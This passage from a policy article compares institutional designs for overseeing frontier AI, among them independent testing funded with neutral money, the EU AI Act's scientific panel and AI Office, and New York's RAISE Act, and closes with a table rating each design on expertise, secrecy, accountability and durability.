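This design limits the influence of the industry's money, because a company that pays for a testing program has little say over the verdict as long as someone else chooses the questions and the pass mark. Companies would also have to sign agreements lasting several years to provide both money and access to their models, including unreleased ones, so a company unhappy with a result could not quietly withdraw. A small group of intelligence officials would help to improve the tests but would not write them. The results would come out in tiers, with only the most dangerous details classified.

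Because current tests are weak, Nguyen and colleagues would also have evaluators certify a company's safety procedures and monitoring rather than one version of a model, which the company may change the next week. They want early results to come with a plain warning that confidence in them is provisional. In the podcast with Klonick and colleagues, Tabassi said that whoever oversees AI has to "build the ruler and use it both at the same time", whereas the Food and Drug Administration started with a settled method, the randomised trial. But the agency dates from 1906, doctors ran the first well-known modern randomised trial in the 1940s, and Congress did not require proof that drugs work until 1962. This history is encouraging for AI because it shows that a regulator can start with crude methods and help develop better ones.

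The plan has two large gaps. It does not specify who would decide on a release after a bad result, so another body would have to do that. It also does not specify where the neutral funding would come from. If Congress supplied it, the standards body would have the same budget problems as CAISI. Foundations could help, but some of the largest donors to AI safety have invested in AI companies.

One advantage of using an existing institution such as RAND is that a president cannot dismiss its head. But a president can cancel its government contracts, which provide much of its income.

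### The European scientific panel and AI Office

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets independent scientists raise an alarm and leaves officials to decide how to respond. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appoints a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at European level, it can send a "qualified alert", with reasons, to the Commission's AI Office.

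The AI Office can investigate without the company's consent. It can demand documents, require access to the source code, and test the model or appoint outside experts to test it. The Commission can then tell the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

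These powers are much stronger than those of any American testing body. The Commission has been able to use them only since 2 August 2026, so there is little experience to judge them by. They also apply mainly after a model is released, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks but not to wait for approval.

The separation resembles the one in CFIUS, where the Director of National Intelligence assesses a threat but has no vote on the deal. It makes it hard for officials to claim that nobody warned them. But the AI Office can decline to act on an alert, and the Act does not require anyone to publish the alert. The panel also cannot demand documents directly from a company, so it depends on the Commission for information.

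The second stage is open to political influence. The AI Office must promote European AI as well as supervise general-purpose models, so it has some of the Commerce Department's conflict of interest. American companies make most frontier models, and in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Commissioners may therefore hesitate to recall an American product, even when the panel's evidence is strong. If Congress copied the design, it could improve it by requiring officials to publish a reply to every alert within a fixed time, with dangerous details removed.

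### State regulators

The president cannot dismiss state officials. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services, whose head the governor appoints. Large frontier developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the office within 72 hours. The office can write rules, charge the developers for its costs, and publish a yearly report. The elected attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar California law, in effect since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report most incidents.

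New York's financial regulator has moved faster than federal agencies before. In August 2012 it accused the British bank Standard Chartered of hiding transactions with Iran and threatened to revoke its licence to operate in the state. Within days the bank agreed to pay $340 million. Federal agencies were still investigating, and reached their own settlements with the bank four months later.

The regulator will have less power over AI companies because they can operate without a state licence. The legislature's first version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban, so New York cannot use the Act to stop a release. The companies also run most of the tests themselves. A $1 million fine is small for the companies that meet the Act's threshold of more than $500 million in yearly revenue.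 State officials have no general access to federal intelligence, so they may not know whether a foreign intelligence service has stolen a model.

State laws could keep information about AI risks available even if officials in Washington stopped publishing anything about them. Companies would still have to publish safety plans and report accidents to people the president did not appoint.

A president cannot repeal state AI laws, so New York's office is safer than CAISI from a single presidential order. In December 2025, however, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. Congress can also override state oversight with a federal law, which could take away most of the office's work. The draft Great American AI Act would override state oversight for three years.

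### The five designs compared

The ratings below assume that each design works roughly as its authors intend.

| Design | Expertise | Secrecy | Accountability | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulatory organisation | Strong: it can pay market salaries | Unclear: Hassabis does not say what it would publish | Mixed: companies can appeal, but the industry may dominate the board | Fairly good with a statute, though the president controls its supervisor |
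| Licensed private auditors | Depends on how well CAISI checks them | Auditors see company secrets; the public may see little of the evidence | Weak: a company may ignore its auditor | Fairly good with a statute; a president could weaken CAISI's supervision |
| Separate standards, tools and evaluation | Potentially strong, but no institution yet does this at scale in the United States | Good: tiered results from the start | Weak: nobody has the job of deciding | Depends on long contracts and a source of neutral money |
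| EU scientific panel and AI Office | Good on paper; too early to judge in use | Mixed: alerts can stay confidential | Good: a court can review fines, though officials can ignore an alert | Strong: only new EU legislation can abolish it |
| State regulators | Weak at testing, with little access to intelligence | Good: companies must publish their safety plans | Good: voters elect the attorney general | Safe from the president, exposed to Congress |
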